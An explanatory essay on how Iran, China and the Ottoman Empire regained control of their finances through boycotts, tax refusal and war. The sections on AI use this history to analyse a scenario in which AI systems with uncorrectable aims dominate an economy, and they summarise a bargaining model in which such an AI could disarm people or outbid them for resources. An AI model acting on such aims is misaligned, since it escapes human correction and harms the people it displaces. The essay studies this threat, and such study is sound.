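# Withholding human cooperation as a lever against economic domination by AI

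## Foreign control of finances in Iran, China and Turkey, and the question it raises about AI

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, foreigners ran or restricted much of the public finances of Iran, China and the Ottoman Empire, the predecessor of modern Turkey. European bondholders collected taxes in Anatolia, a British official headed the Chinese customs, and a British-owned bank had the sole right to issue banknotes in Iran. No foreign power had annexed these countries, and each kept its own ruler, army and flag. Between the 1890s and the 1940s, all three took back most of the control of their finances through boycotts, tax refusal, nationalist politics and war.

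The foreigners had better armies and far more money, but they still depended on local people to grow the tobacco, buy the salt, load the ships and keep the tax registers, and those people could refuse. The three cases raise a similar question about AI. If AI systems, or the few people who direct them, came to decide how an economy uses most of its resources, could everyone else regain control by withholding cooperation, that is, by refusing to work, buy, pay, serve or obey? The answer depends largely on how much the AI systems, or the people directing them, would still rely on everyone else.

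### How a country keeps its flag and loses its revenue

Under foreign financial control, creditors or treaty powers run or restrict a country's taxes, tariffs or monopolies while its own government stays formally sovereign. Part of this control came from treaties, known as capitulations in the Ottoman Empire and Iran and as unequal treaties in China, which exempted foreigners from local courts and many taxes and capped the duties a government could charge on trade.

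Birdal explains in *Ottoman Borrowing in the Pre-OPDA Period* that the Ottoman capitulations began as voluntary grants. Early sultans hoped that privileges for foreign merchants would increase trade and therefore customs revenue. By the nineteenth century the empire was too weak to withdraw them. An 1838 treaty with Britain set duties of 5 percent on imports and 12 percent on exports. It also cut the duty foreigners paid on goods moving inside the empire to 3 percent, while Ottoman merchants still paid 8 percent. Apart from tax on real estate, foreigners owed no direct tax unless their own governments agreed to it, and the treaties barred the state from setting up monopolies in anything but salt and tobacco.

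The Ottoman government needed foreign permission to raise its own import duty. It raised the rate to 8 percent in 1861 and to 11 percent only in 1907. In 1914, close to bankruptcy, it wanted to add another four percentage points. France and Russia agreed to the increase on certain conditions, but Britain and Germany blocked it because they had tied it to their dispute over the Baghdad Railway, according to Ozavci, in 1914-1918-online's *War Finance (Ottoman Empire)* (2017).

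Debt reduced these governments' control over their finances more than the treaties did. Birdal models the underlying problem as a simple game. A foreigner lends a government 1 unit of money for a year at interest *r*, and the government invests it at a higher return, *x*. At the end of the year, the government can repay and keep *x* − *r*, or default and keep *x* + 1. If the game ends there, default always pays better, so a lender who foresees this will not lend. Lending makes sense only if default would harm the borrower or if the borrower gives up the means of defaulting. A government that lets its creditors collect a pledged tax themselves gives up those means in an extreme form, because the money never reaches the treasury and a desperate minister cannot spend it on something else.

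Governments also sold concessions, which gave a foreign company a monopoly or other right over a trade or resource, typically for an annual payment and a share of the profits. These sales brought quick cash to rulers who had few other ways of raising it.

### The Ottoman Public Debt Administration

The Ottoman government took its first foreign loan in 1854, during the Crimean War, and defaulted in 1875. By Birdal's figures, it took on £228 million of debt before 1881 but received only about £123 million in cash, because it had to sell its bonds far below face value. After it lost a war with Russia, the European powers at the Berlin Congress of 1878 recommended that an international commission, appointed by the creditor governments, supervise the revenues pledged to the debt. The sultan's ministers preferred to deal with the bondholders directly.

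The resulting Decree of Muharrem of December 1881 cut the defaulted debt from about £253 million to £106 million. In return, it created the Ottoman Public Debt Administration, with the right to collect a set of taxes until the empire had paid off the rest. The administration's council had seven members: one each for the French, German, Austro-Hungarian, Italian and Ottoman bondholders, one for the British and Dutch bondholders together, and one for the Istanbul bankers whose loans had priority. Bondholder organizations chose the foreign delegates, though Birdal notes that governments sometimes picked them in practice.

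The decree gave the council the income from the state tobacco and salt monopolies, from taxes on alcohol, stamps and fish, and from a tithe on silk in some districts. It also gave the council payments due from Bulgaria, Eastern Rumelia and Cyprus. Together these came to more than a third of state revenue. The council leased the tobacco monopoly to the Régie, a company headed by the Anglo-French Imperial Ottoman Bank.

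The council's share then grew, largely because the government kept offering it more. Lenders trusted the council but not the treasury, so loans backed by the council carried lower interest. Birdal finds that the interest on Ottoman bonds averaged 5.7 percentage points more than on safe British government bonds before 1881, and 2.1 points more afterwards. Each new loan tended to bring another tax under foreign supervision. By 1898 the council was collecting more outside the terms of the decree than under them. Ozavci reports an estimate for June 1914 that put state revenue at 28.2 million liras, of which about 14 million would go to the Debt Administration. The army, navy and gendarmerie needed some 8.5 million of what remained, and the budget was in deficit.

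The bondholders wanted interest and a rising price for their bonds. For that they needed Ottoman subjects to keep smoking taxed tobacco, buying taxed salt and raising silkworms, and local staff who knew what each village produced. The Ottoman state had already learned how much tax collection depended on such knowledge. In 1839 it tried to replace its tax farmers, private contractors who paid in advance for the right to collect taxes, with salaried officials. The officials lacked local knowledge and connections, and the tax farmers opposed them. Revenue from the tithe on crops fell drastically in 1840, and the government brought the tax farmers back.

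The bondholders needed the sultan too, and he had his own reasons to cooperate. The arrangement gave him cheaper loans and drew anger away from him, since tobacco growers directed their protests at the Régie's officials. He was the most important of the intermediaries, meaning the local rulers, officials, merchants, police and soldiers through whom a dominant party acts.

### China's customs and salt

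Foreign management of the Chinese customs began as an emergency measure. In 1853 rebels captured the walled city of Shanghai, one of the treaty ports that China had opened to foreign trade after losing the first Opium War. Brunero, in *Britain's Imperial Cornerstone in China* (2006), describes how the British, American and French consuls met the city's senior Chinese official in June 1854 and agreed that foreign inspectors would run its customs house. The official would appoint the inspectors the consuls chose. The system spread to the other treaty ports and became the Maritime Customs Service, which was headed by British inspectors general until 1943.

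The customs service was legally a department of the Chinese state. Robert Hart, who led it from 1863 to 1911, reminded his staff that it was "a Chinese and not a Foreign Service". He got the post because the imperial court had been able to dismiss his predecessor, Horatio Nelson Lay, who had tried to put a Chinese-funded war fleet under his personal control. No foreign power intervened. Yet one of Hart's successors, Frederick Maze, thought of the service as an outpost of the British Empire. Both descriptions were partly right. After running costs and foreign loans were paid, the surplus went to the Chinese government and was one of its main sources of income, but the government could not change the customs rates.

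The treaties held China's tariff at about 5 percent of the value of the goods, which gave foreign merchants the low, predictable rate they wanted. Customs revenue became the main security for foreign loans to China. After the Boxer Rising of 1900, a popular revolt against foreign intrusion, the foreign powers also made China pay their indemnities from this revenue.

All of this depended on Chinese labor. According to Brunero, the service employed 12,389 Chinese and 1,387 foreigners in 1907, a ratio of about nine to one. Chinese clerks translated, acted as go-betweens and did the routine office work for lower pay, but none held a responsible post among the senior office staff until after 1928. Outside the customs house, foreign trade relied on Chinese merchants, boatmen and dockers, and on customers inland.

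The Salt Inspectorate applied a similar arrangement to an internal tax. *From Colonial India to Semi-Colonial Republican China* (Strauss, 2023) says that an international consortium imposed it on a weak Chinese government from 1913, and that the Inspectorate's founder, Sir Richard Dane, had long experience of the salt tax in British India. Lenders had an interest in the revenue because several loans were secured on Chinese salt, including the £25 million Reorganisation Loan of 1913, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1926). In October 1913, the Chinese finance minister agreed that Dane's foreign district officers and co-directors would receive all the salt revenue directly, according to a cable in the Dominion, *Chinese Salt Tax* (1913). They still relied on Chinese officials, salt makers and merchants and, as central authority broke down, on provincial commanders who could let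 the money pass or keep it.

### Iran's concessions, bank and customs

Iran's shahs gave up control piecemeal, not to a single institution like the Ottoman debt council. The Treaty of Turkmenchay, which Russia imposed in 1828 after a war, set a 5 percent duty and gave Russian subjects legal privileges. Other powers obtained similar terms. In 1889 Baron Julius de Reuter, the founder of the news agency, received a concession for the Imperial Bank of Persia, including the sole right to issue banknotes. The next year the shah granted a British officer, G. F. Talbot, a fifty-year monopoly over the purchase, sale and export of Iranian tobacco, but a boycott soon forced the shah to cancel it. An oil concession to William Knox D'Arcy followed in 1901.

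Iran's government hired Belgian officials to reform its customs in 1898 and put one of them, Joseph Naus, in charge. The Belgians answered to the shah, not to a committee of creditors. But Iran also used its customs revenue as security for loans. The Imperial Bank lent against the revenue of the Gulf ports in 1892, and in 1900 Russia lent 22.5 million roubles against most of the rest. Naus then negotiated a new tariff that suited Russian trade.

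The tobacco company wanted monopoly profit, which required growers to sell to it, merchants to give up their own trade and smokers to keep buying. The bank earned money from lending, exchange and issuing notes. Its notes had value only while traders in the bazaar accepted them, and merchants could also collect the notes and demand silver for all of them. Russia wanted trade and interest, and for both it needed Iranian importers and muleteers to bring goods through the customs posts rather than around them.

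### Four routes back to control

People in the three countries resisted in four main ways, often several at once:

- Boycott: people refuse to buy from, sell to or work for the foreign enterprise. Strikes belong here as well.
- Tax refusal: people stop paying the collector, or smuggle goods past him.
- Nationalist mobilization: a political movement gathers enough support to make a government cancel or renegotiate foreign privileges, or to become that government.
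- War: a state or movement fights until the foreign powers can no longer enforce their claims, or no longer think it worth the cost.

Boycotts and tax refusal work by withholding something the other side needs. War can succeed even against an opponent that needs nothing from the people fighting it, if they can do enough damage. Mobilization may rely on withholding or on doing damage.

| Country | What it recovered | When |
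|---|---|---|
| Iran | The tobacco trade | 1892 |
| Iran | Legal authority over foreigners; freedom to set tariffs | 1928 |
| Iran | The right to issue banknotes | 1930 |
| China | Freedom to set tariffs | 1929 (Japan agreed in 1930) |
| China | Legal authority over British and American citizens | 1943 |
| Turkey | Legal authority over foreigners | Claimed in 1914, recognized by treaty in 1923 |
| Turkey | Taxes assigned to the debt council | Payments suspended in 1914, decree repudiated by 1924 |
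| Turkey | Freedom to set tariffs | 1929 |

The dates simplify the events. Foreign control of Ottoman finances tightened after the empire's defeat in the First World War. The Evening Post's *Turkey's Debts* (1920) carried a cable announcing that the British, French and Italian delegates on the debt board were about to take control of all of Turkey's finances. Legal rights and actual control also ended at different times. Hansard (1924) records a British minister telling Parliament on 5 May that the Treaty of Lausanne had left the debt council's claims on Turkish taxes intact, and another confirming on 27 May that he had heard Turkey had repudiated the decree on which those claims rested.

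### Two versions of economic domination by AI

Under economic domination by AI, AI systems or the few people who direct them decide how an economy uses most of its resources, while human institutions remain in place. Because those institutions remain, the Ottoman debt council is a closer comparison than a conquered colony. Parliaments would still sit and courts would still hear cases, much as the sultan still issued decrees, but they would have little say over where the money went.

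In one version, the AI systems have aims that their makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct. In the other, the systems obey a small group, such as the owners of a company or the heads of a government.

A small group that wants to run an economy has always needed a much larger one to do the work, keep the accounts and guard the buildings. Those people can refuse, so the group has to pay, persuade or frighten them. If AI systems can do the same jobs, their refusal does the group less harm, which is why some writers argue that automation weakens people's control over their institutions. The group might still need customers, courts willing to uphold its property rights, or workers for whatever the machines do badly.

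AI systems with their own aims would not need wages or pensions, but would need electricity, chips, buildings and repairs. People could withhold these as long as they were the ones supplying them. How long this leverage would last depends on how quickly machines could take over the supply, and on whether the people who control it would act together.

It also depends on what the dominant party wants. The bondholders of 1881 wanted a cash income, which came from Ottoman subjects who had to be alive, at work and able to afford tobacco. Birdal observes that this tied the delegates' interests closely to the state of the Ottoman economy, and that they often went against their own governments' policies to protect it. An AI system that wanted land and energy for its own purposes might have no such stake in the people living there. A small group of human rulers might have one, if only because they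 wanted subjects, but it would be weaker than the stake of rulers who lived off their subjects' taxes.

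## Why refusing to cooperate gives power, and when it stops doing so

Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, argued for withholding cooperation around 1550, while he was still a student. His *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* points out that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like everyone else. The eyes that spy for him and the hands that strike for him belong to his subjects, and if they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone having to fight him. La Boétie thought many people went on serving because they profited from the tyranny. Five or six favorites profit directly from the tyrant, some six hundred people profit under those favorites, and six thousand profit under the six hundred.

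In the twentieth century, the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent action on the same idea. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, argued that the practice and results of such action depend directly on the use of power. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, explains that Sharp divided society into rulers and subjects and traced a ruler's power to six sources: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, material resources, sanctions, and intangible factors. All six depend on subjects' obedience and cooperation, so a ruler loses the means to rule when enough subjects actively refuse. Disapproval alone is not enough, because a clerk who despises the government but keeps its tax records is still helping to run it.

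Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, including strikes, consumer boycotts, tax refusal and the withdrawal of bank deposits, as Martin and Varney (2003) note in *Nonviolence theory*. He thought they could succeed by conversion, accommodation or coercion. Martin and Varney find all three in the fall of Indonesia's President Suharto in 1998, after soldiers had killed four student protesters. A few members of the elite came to believe that the country needed change, others backed limited change to protect their own positions, and Suharto resigned against his will. Coercion can work on an opponent whom nobody can persuade, but only if the opponent needs something that people can take away.

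### People who obey because they must

Sharp's account covers people who obey under threat. Most people who obey a government or an employer have not agreed to anything and would lose their job, their home or their life if they refused, so "consent" seems a strange word for their obedience. Sharp included fear of punishment among the reasons people obey, along with habit, self-interest, a sense of duty, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of confidence. Someone who works out of fear still does work that the ruler needs, and the ruler loses that work if the person stops.

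In 1953 even prisoners in the Vorkuta labor camps, in the Soviet far north, went on strike over their conditions. A chapter in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence* describes how Russian guards slipped them supplies and spread leaflets between the camps, until soldiers who spoke no Russian replaced the guards. By that account the strike lasted more than three months, ended when food and fuel ran short, and won some of the prisoners' demands. Other histories describe a much shorter strike, which troops ended by firing on the prisoners. Either way, the prisoners could withhold labor the state wanted, but they relied on the state for food and could not stop it from shooting.

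Martin's main criticism concerns how institutions shape what people can do. He imagines factory workers who walk out and set up production somewhere else. In practice, the new site belongs to someone, the police evict them, and the old company easily hires replacements. The workers may also disagree, because pay, status, sex and ethnicity divide them and many live better than their parents did. In a bureaucracy nearly everyone both gives and takes orders, so it is hard to say who the ruler is. Martin concludes that Sharp explains refusal too much through individual decisions and too little through property, organization and technology.

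Martin also defends Sharp, arguing that experienced organizers usually know their local institutions well enough to supply the analysis Sharp left out, whereas theories of capitalism or bureaucracy rarely help anyone decide what to do next. Koen Koch argued that modern states have accumulated so many sources of power that losing popular support would hardly affect them. Martin replies that Koch was thinking only of people outside the state. Sharp also counted officials, police and soldiers among those whose obedience a ruler needs.

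That is a good answer to Koch as long as people do those jobs, but it would not be if a government's records, surveillance and weapons worked without them. It also doesn't refute the factory example, because the workers there did withdraw their cooperation and the company bought the same labor from someone else.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson had already built replacement into a theory of power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom. He treated power as a feature of a relationship and defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. His rule is that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

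P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A when B wants what A can provide more strongly, and less when B can get it elsewhere more easily. Emerson's example is a home builder who needs a loan. The more the builder wants the house, and the fewer other lenders there are, the more the lender can demand. After its default, the Ottoman treasury was in much the same position as the builder.

The rule applies in both directions. The Ottoman treasury needed credit, which gave the bondholders power over it, but the debt council needed tobacco revenue, which gave Ottoman smokers power over the bondholders. Emerson thought that two parties who need each other badly can each make the other do a great deal, so equal dependence does not cancel power out. He measured one side's advantage as the difference between the two dependences.

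His account of two children who play together shows the effect of replacement. While each is the other's only playmate, they take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends the first. The second child is as good a playmate as before and wants to play just as much, but the first now has someone else to play with and gradually gets his way more often.

The weaker side can restore the balance by wanting less of what the stronger side offers or by finding another source for it. It can also give the stronger side something new to value, such as status. Or it can cut off the stronger side's alternatives, usually by acting together with everyone else who could supply the same thing. Emerson gave organized labor as an example. If the third child agreed to play only when the second joined in, the first could no longer turn to one when the other refused.

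Emerson left the exact relation between wanting and availability to later research, so his rule gives only the direction in which power changes. He also defined dependence very broadly, and thought it covered most or all of the forms of power that other writers had listed. By this definition, a man held at gunpoint "depends" on the gunman for his life. Threats are better kept separate when studying the withholding of cooperation, because a bomb can hurt an employer who never needed anything from the bomber, whereas a strike deprives the employer of something the strikers used to provide.

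### When the ruler does not need the people who refuse

By Emerson's rule, people have little power over a ruler who can do without them. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung addressed a related problem in a 1989 essay on Israel and Palestine, where he proposed a "great chain of nonviolence". According to the online bibliography civilresistance.info, he was concerned with the social and psychological distance between oppressors and oppressed. If the oppressors see too little of themselves in the people they oppress, protest and suffering do not move them. The oppressed then need somebody closer to the oppressors to intercede, and may need several groups in between, each able to influence the next.

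Martin and Varney describe a similar weakness in Gandhi's hope that voluntary suffering would open opponents' hearts. Opponents who never meet their victims are hard to reach this way. Bomber crews, for instance, feel the effects of their violence far less than infantrymen who fight hand to hand.

The chapter in *Legacy and Future of Nonviolence* extends Galtung's argument about distance to cover need as well. It argues that a ruler can be as ruthless toward subjects he wants nothing from as toward subjects he considers less than human, and that most brutal rulers have had both reasons to be ruthless. Such subjects can still put pressure on him through a third party he needs. The prisoners at Vorkuta did this on a small scale when they won over their guards.

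The chapter's largest example is the Vietnam War. The American government needed nothing from the Vietnamese communists, but it did need voters, soldiers fit to fight, a younger generation that shared its values, and order at home. Draft resisters, protesters and disaffected soldiers put all of these at risk, and the chapter therefore credits American nonviolence with ending the war. But Americans protested in large part because the Vietnamese were killing American soldiers, which the chapter leaves out. The pressure did pass through a third party, but it came partly from damage done in battle.

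The chapter treats the American civil rights movement in the same way. It claims that Black southerners had very little that the southern white establishment depended on, so they appealed to northerners, who had influence in Washington, and Washington then put pressure on the South. The claim about dependence is too strong, since Black riders made up most of the bus passengers in Montgomery, Alabama, before they boycotted the buses in 1955. But federal law did come through the appeal to northerners.

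A chain of this kind works only if it ends with people the ruler cannot do without. In Iran, China and the Ottoman Empire, those people were often the intermediaries. If AI systems took over the intermediaries' work, people the dominant party did not need would have fewer ways to influence it through others.

### A bargaining model with AI as the stronger party

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, turns these ideas into a mathematical model. In biology, mutualism is a relationship that benefits both partners. Mohseni asks whether mutual need alone could sustain such a relationship between people and far more capable AI systems. For this part of the argument, he assumes that the AI does not care about people at all and gives them resources only when it gets something in return. He defines an AI's "goal" as whatever its behavior reliably promotes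 and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system.

People and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x*, and the AI keeps 1 − *x*. The other quantities are these:

- κ (kappa) is the AI's capability, meaning how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources.
- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps human labor, institutions and infrastructure going.
- θ (theta) is the AI's independence. If people get less than x̄ and stop contributing, the AI's productivity falls to the fraction θ of its full level. At θ = 0 it can do nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing.
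- γ (gamma) is the imposed cost, meaning the damage people can do if bargaining fails, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources at full productivity.
- x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose first that people can do no damage, so γ = 0. If they cooperate in return for a share *x* that is at least x̄, the AI runs at full productivity on what is left and produces κ(1 − *x*). If it does without them, it has all the resources but runs at the fraction θ, and produces κθ. It gains from the deal only if

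κ(1 − *x*) > κθ

Dividing both sides by κ gives *x* < 1 − θ, so the AI will give up at most 1 − θ. This is its dependence on people, the part of its gains that it would lose without them.

An AI system's capability does not affect the largest share of its output worth paying for people's help. If the system becomes ten times as capable while its independence stays the same, it loses ten times as much output when people refuse, but it can also produce ten times as much without them, so the share does not change. A very capable AI that still needed people for half of its output would therefore have reason to pay them well, but even a much weaker AI would have no reason to pay people it did not need.

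If people can also do damage, the AI expects only κθ − κγ after a breakdown. It will then accept any deal that leaves it more than that, which raises the largest share it would concede to 1 − θ + γ. People need more than x_h to come out ahead. So an AI that does not care about them will accept such a share only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

While the AI still needs people, the share must also be at least x̄, or they could not go on contributing.

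An AI's capability affects γ because γ is the fraction of the AI's potential output that people can destroy. If people can destroy 50 units of output, γ is 0.05 for an AI able to produce 1,000 units and 0.005 for one able to produce 10,000. γ shrinks unless the damage people can do grows at least as fast as the AI's potential output. Cutting off power to a tenth of all data centers might meet that condition, but only while people could still do it.

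Mohseni does not count a peace that rests only on people's ability to do damage as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if people did not exist. The AI would also have a reason to disarm them, whereas one that depended on people would have a reason to keep them working, at least until it found a replacement.

### A worked example

To find x_h, Mohseni models people's payoff as 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises *s*. People get the same payoff as before when *sx* = 1, so x_h = 1/*s*.

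If AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, then x_h is 0.25, and people would be as well off with a quarter of the resources as they once were with all of them. Suppose the smallest share that keeps human labor going is 0.10.

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would give up if people could do no damage | Imposed cost (γ) people need for a share above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
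| 0.6 | 0.40 | None |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | More than 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0 | More than 0.25 |

At θ = 0.6, any share between 0.25 and 0.40 leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other. At θ = 0.8, no share does, although the AI still needs people for a fifth of its output. It would willingly give them the 0.10 share that keeps them working, and they could push it up to 0.20. But even with a share of 0.20, people would be working for only about 87 percent of the payoff they had before AI.

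To get back to where they started, people would have to be able to do damage worth more than 5 percent of what the AI could produce, or more than 25 percent if the AI needed nobody.

The result depends on how much people gain from AI's technology. If resources in human hands became ten times as productive, x_h would fall to 0.10, and a good deal would again be possible at θ = 0.8. At θ = 1, no rise in productivity would be enough, because the AI would get nothing in return for any share it gave up.

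### Why being needed may not pay

At θ = 0.6, the AI would rather give people any share from 0.10 to just under 0.40 than do without them. Only the upper half of that range leaves people better off than before AI. Where their share falls in the range depends partly on bargaining power, by which Mohseni means advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to make a binding commitment. It also depends on what would happen to people if bargaining failed.

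If cooperation breaks down after people have built an economy around AI, they could lose part of what they had before, either in a fight or because the AI outbids them for land, energy and materials. Mohseni writes δ (delta) for the fraction of their earlier payoff that they would lose. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people end up with the larger of their payoff after a breakdown and their payoff from the minimum share x̄.

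Suppose that in the example a breakdown would take away half of what people had before AI, leaving them with a payoff of about 0.32. A share of 0.10 gives them about 0.33, so a strong enough AI could offer that and expect them to accept. They would end up with roughly half of their payoff before AI, even though the AI could have made them better off. The same can happen even if the AI depends on people completely.

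Mohseni also solved the model at 16,384 combinations of values. At 62.3 percent of them, some share would have left both sides better off, but the bargain reached such a share at only 36.8 percent. Bargaining power accounts for the difference. The percentages depend on the ranges of values he chose, so they do not estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Suppliers who can undercut each other

The Chinese customs service needed its low-paid Chinese clerks as a group, but it probably did not need any one of them. Mohseni proves a general version of this point.

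He supposes that two or more identical groups can each supply an input the AI needs, and that the AI needs only one of them. Each group names the payoff it wants, and the AI chooses the group that asks for the least. If one group asks for more than it would have without a deal, another can ask for slightly less and still gain. The groups therefore undercut each other until the payoff equals what a group would have without a deal, so none of them gains from supplying the input. This holds even at θ = 0, when the AI can produce nothing without the input.

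Competition among AI systems can help people, because systems that bid for human partners push the human share up, though never above 1 − θ. The systems may not compete at all if they are copies of one model or if one company runs them.

People can therefore gain from an input only if it is a chokepoint, meaning that one group, or several acting together, controls it and the AI cannot buy it elsewhere. Acting together in this way is what Emerson calls a coalition. A union of qualified technicians may achieve little if it covers only half of them and the other half will do the work, but it could ask for much of what their work is worth if it covered them all.

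A chokepoint benefits the people who control it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing equipment and supplies that the AI needs. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI gives no weight to human welfare. At θ = 0.5, the rest of the population stays better off than before AI only if the AI gives human welfare a weight of at least 0.81, on a scale where 0 means it pursues only its own goal and 1 means it pursues only human welfare.

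Mohseni gave everyone else less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown, and the gap at θ = 0.5 comes entirely from those two assumptions. Both assumptions seem reasonable for people who can easily replace one another, but the example does not prove them.

### Using the model on real cases

Mohseni did not measure any of these quantities in the world. He assumes that AI systems will become more independent as they become more capable, and gives reasons to expect this, but does not derive it from the model. In most of his results, people bargain as one party and the AI as another. Real parties are less united. The Ottoman sultan and his tobacco growers, for instance, wanted different things.

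He also assumes that the AI can always use more resources. An AI that could achieve all its goals with half of them would lose nothing by leaving people the other half. Several objections to his conclusion are based on AIs having limited goals like these. He has further results on whether people would halt AI development before they lost their leverage.

The model's biggest problem when applied to historical cases is that it leaves out time. An employer who could train a new workforce in a year may be close to full independence in the long run and still go bankrupt during a six-week strike. Someone studying a real refusal has to ask both whether the stronger party could find a replacement and how quickly.

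With that addition, the theory suggests three questions to put to any case in which people refused to cooperate:

1. What did they withhold, and how much of the stronger party's gain depended on it? A boycott of tobacco hurts a company that lives on tobacco far more than it hurts a bank with other business.
2. Could the stronger party replace it? It might find other workers, buyers or suppliers, or it might use machines. The answer depends on how quickly and cheaply it could do so, and on whether the people refusing could keep others from stepping in.
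3. What else imposed a cost? Riots, war, a rival power or a financial crisis may have hurt the stronger party at the same time. If so, it may have given way for reasons that had little to do with needing anyone's cooperation.

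## Boycotts and strikes

### The Iranian tobacco protest, 1890–92

In March 1890 the shah sold G. F. Talbot a monopoly over Iranian tobacco. About 2.5 million of perhaps 8 million Iranians smoked at the time, according to Matthee's *Iranian Tobacco Protest Movement*. Some 200,000 people made a living from the crop. Talbot's rights passed to a British company, the Imperial Tobacco Corporation of Persia, whose prospectus is in the Qatar Digital Library's *Lord Curzon's Notes on Persia*. The company had the sole right for fifty years to buy, sell and process tobacco grown in Iran. Growers had to register with it, traders needed its license, and nobody could transport tobacco without its permission. The Iranian government agreed to punish anyone who broke these rules. In return the shah would receive £15,000 a year, plus a quarter of the profit left after the company covered its expenses and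 a 6 percent return on capital.

The company based its profit forecast on the Régie, the Ottoman tobacco monopoly. In 1889 the Régie had made £838,000, before paying rent to the Ottoman state, from a population of about 15 million. The company put Iran's population at 10 million, assumed that Iranians smoked as much as Ottoman subjects, and so expected two-thirds as much profit, or about £558,000 a year. The shah could have received at most about £154,500 from that. The Régie paid £630,000 a year in rent alone, and the company presented the difference to investors as an advantage.

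In the spring of 1891 the company's agents began to arrive and gave owners six months to sell all local tobacco to them, according to *Tobacco Protest, Iran*. This threatened Iran's big merchants, who controlled most of the wholesale and export trade in tobacco. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Qajar Dynasty viii. “Big Merchants” in the Late Qajar Period* puts their number at 250 to 350. They had agents in Iran's main cities and in Istanbul, Baghdad and Bombay, and they lent money to the shah, his officials and senior clerics. Many clerics came from merchant families and relied on merchants' donations. Some also drew income from land where tobacco grew.

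Tehran's tobacco merchants petitioned the shah in February 1891. Protests then broke out in Shiraz, the center of the main tobacco region, and the government exiled a leading cleric from the city. The exile brought out larger crowds and put the cleric in touch with senior colleagues in Ottoman Iraq, beyond the shah's reach. In Tabriz the demonstrations became so threatening that the shah suspended the monopoly there. In Isfahan a merchant burned his stock rather than sell it cheaply to the company, and merchants and clerics swore not to smoke until the shah cancelled the concession.

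In December a religious ruling extended the Isfahan boycott to the whole country. People attributed it to Mirza Hasan Shirazi, the leading Shiite cleric, who lived at Samarra in Iraq and had already telegraphed the shah to condemn the concessions. Some doubted at first that he had written it, but smokers obeyed it anyway, at least in public, and even the shah's wives and servants refused to smoke. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, the telegraph kept protesters in distant cities in frequent contact. The shah had earlier sold telegraph rights to mostly British interests, as Matthee notes, so foreign concessions had helped build the network the protesters used.

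Historians disagree about who led the movement. Encyclopaedia Iranica gives the merchants the central role and treats the clerics as the movement's public face, though it also says that most clerics joined on their own initiative. According to Matthee, some historians think the clerics were largely protecting their own incomes, while historians working in the Islamic Republic have tended to portray them as selfless heroes.

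The shah tried persuasion and arrests, and deported one of the richest merchants from Tehran. Then he offered to cancel the monopoly inside Iran and leave the company only the export trade. By the company's figures, Iranians smoked about twelve times as much tobacco as they exported, so the offer covered most of the business. The protesters still refused. In January 1892 troops in Tehran fired on a crowd of men and women and killed at least seven, and the shah cancelled the rest of the concession.

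### Why the shah gave way

The boycotters withheld nearly everything the company hoped to gain from Iran. It could not replace them with other smokers, because the export trade was far too small. Yet a boycott of some weeks could do only modest damage to a fifty-year monopoly. The company also had a contract, which the shah had promised to enforce.

The company lost its monopoly because the shah could no longer enforce it safely. Matthee writes that the shah saw that his authority and the country's stability were at stake. Some clerics were calling for holy war, and the smoking ban showed everyone, down to the servants in his palace, how many of his subjects would obey a cleric in Iraq rather than him. His only modern military force was the Cossack Brigade, which had Russian officers, and Russia wanted the concession cancelled.

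Russia had objected to the monopoly from the start, arguing that it violated Russian merchants' trading rights under the Treaty of Turkmenchay, and Russian officials encouraged some of the protests. Matthee thinks the popular reaction was much more decisive than Russia's opposition. The timing supports him, since Russia's protests in 1890 didn't stop the concession, while the shah gave it up within weeks of the nationwide ban. But nobody can say what the shah would have done if Russia had backed the company.

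### The debt that followed

Iran had to compensate the tobacco company. To do so, the government borrowed £500,000 from the Imperial Bank of Persia at 6 percent, secured on the Gulf customs, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *Military report on Tehran and adjacent Provinces of North-West Persia* (1922). The interest came to £30,000 a year, twice the fixed rent the company would have paid the shah. The report's compiler, a British staff officer, traced Iran's national debt to this loan.

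When Russia lent Iran a larger sum in 1900, it required the government to repay the bank out of the loan and not to borrow from any other foreign power for ten years. Iranians had recovered their tobacco trade, but part of their customs revenue now went to foreign lenders. Some of the boycott's cost fell on people who paid duty at the Gulf ports rather than on the company's shareholders.

The same merchants had much less success against the Belgian-run customs service, which by 1903 had raised the duty on imported Indian tea from 2.5 percent to about 92.5 percent. Merchants protested for five years, and in 1905 a group of Tehran dealers and moneychangers shut their shops and took refuge in a shrine, but the shah kept Joseph Naus in charge of customs. The government had more to lose this time. Encyclopaedia Iranica reports that customs receipts rose from 15 million to 34 million qerans between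 1898 and 1903, and by then supplied over half of the government's tax income.

The D'Arcy oil concession drew no comparable protest from the merchants. Few of them traded in crude oil, and most of its buyers would be abroad, so nothing like the smokers' boycott was possible. Pressure on the oil company came later, partly from strikes by its workers.

### The Ottoman boycott of Austria-Hungary, 1908–09

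In October 1908 Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia and Herzegovina, which it had administered since 1878 but which still legally belonged to the Ottoman Empire. The Ottoman government could not fight for the provinces. People in Ottoman ports responded by refusing to handle Austrian ships or buy Austrian goods.

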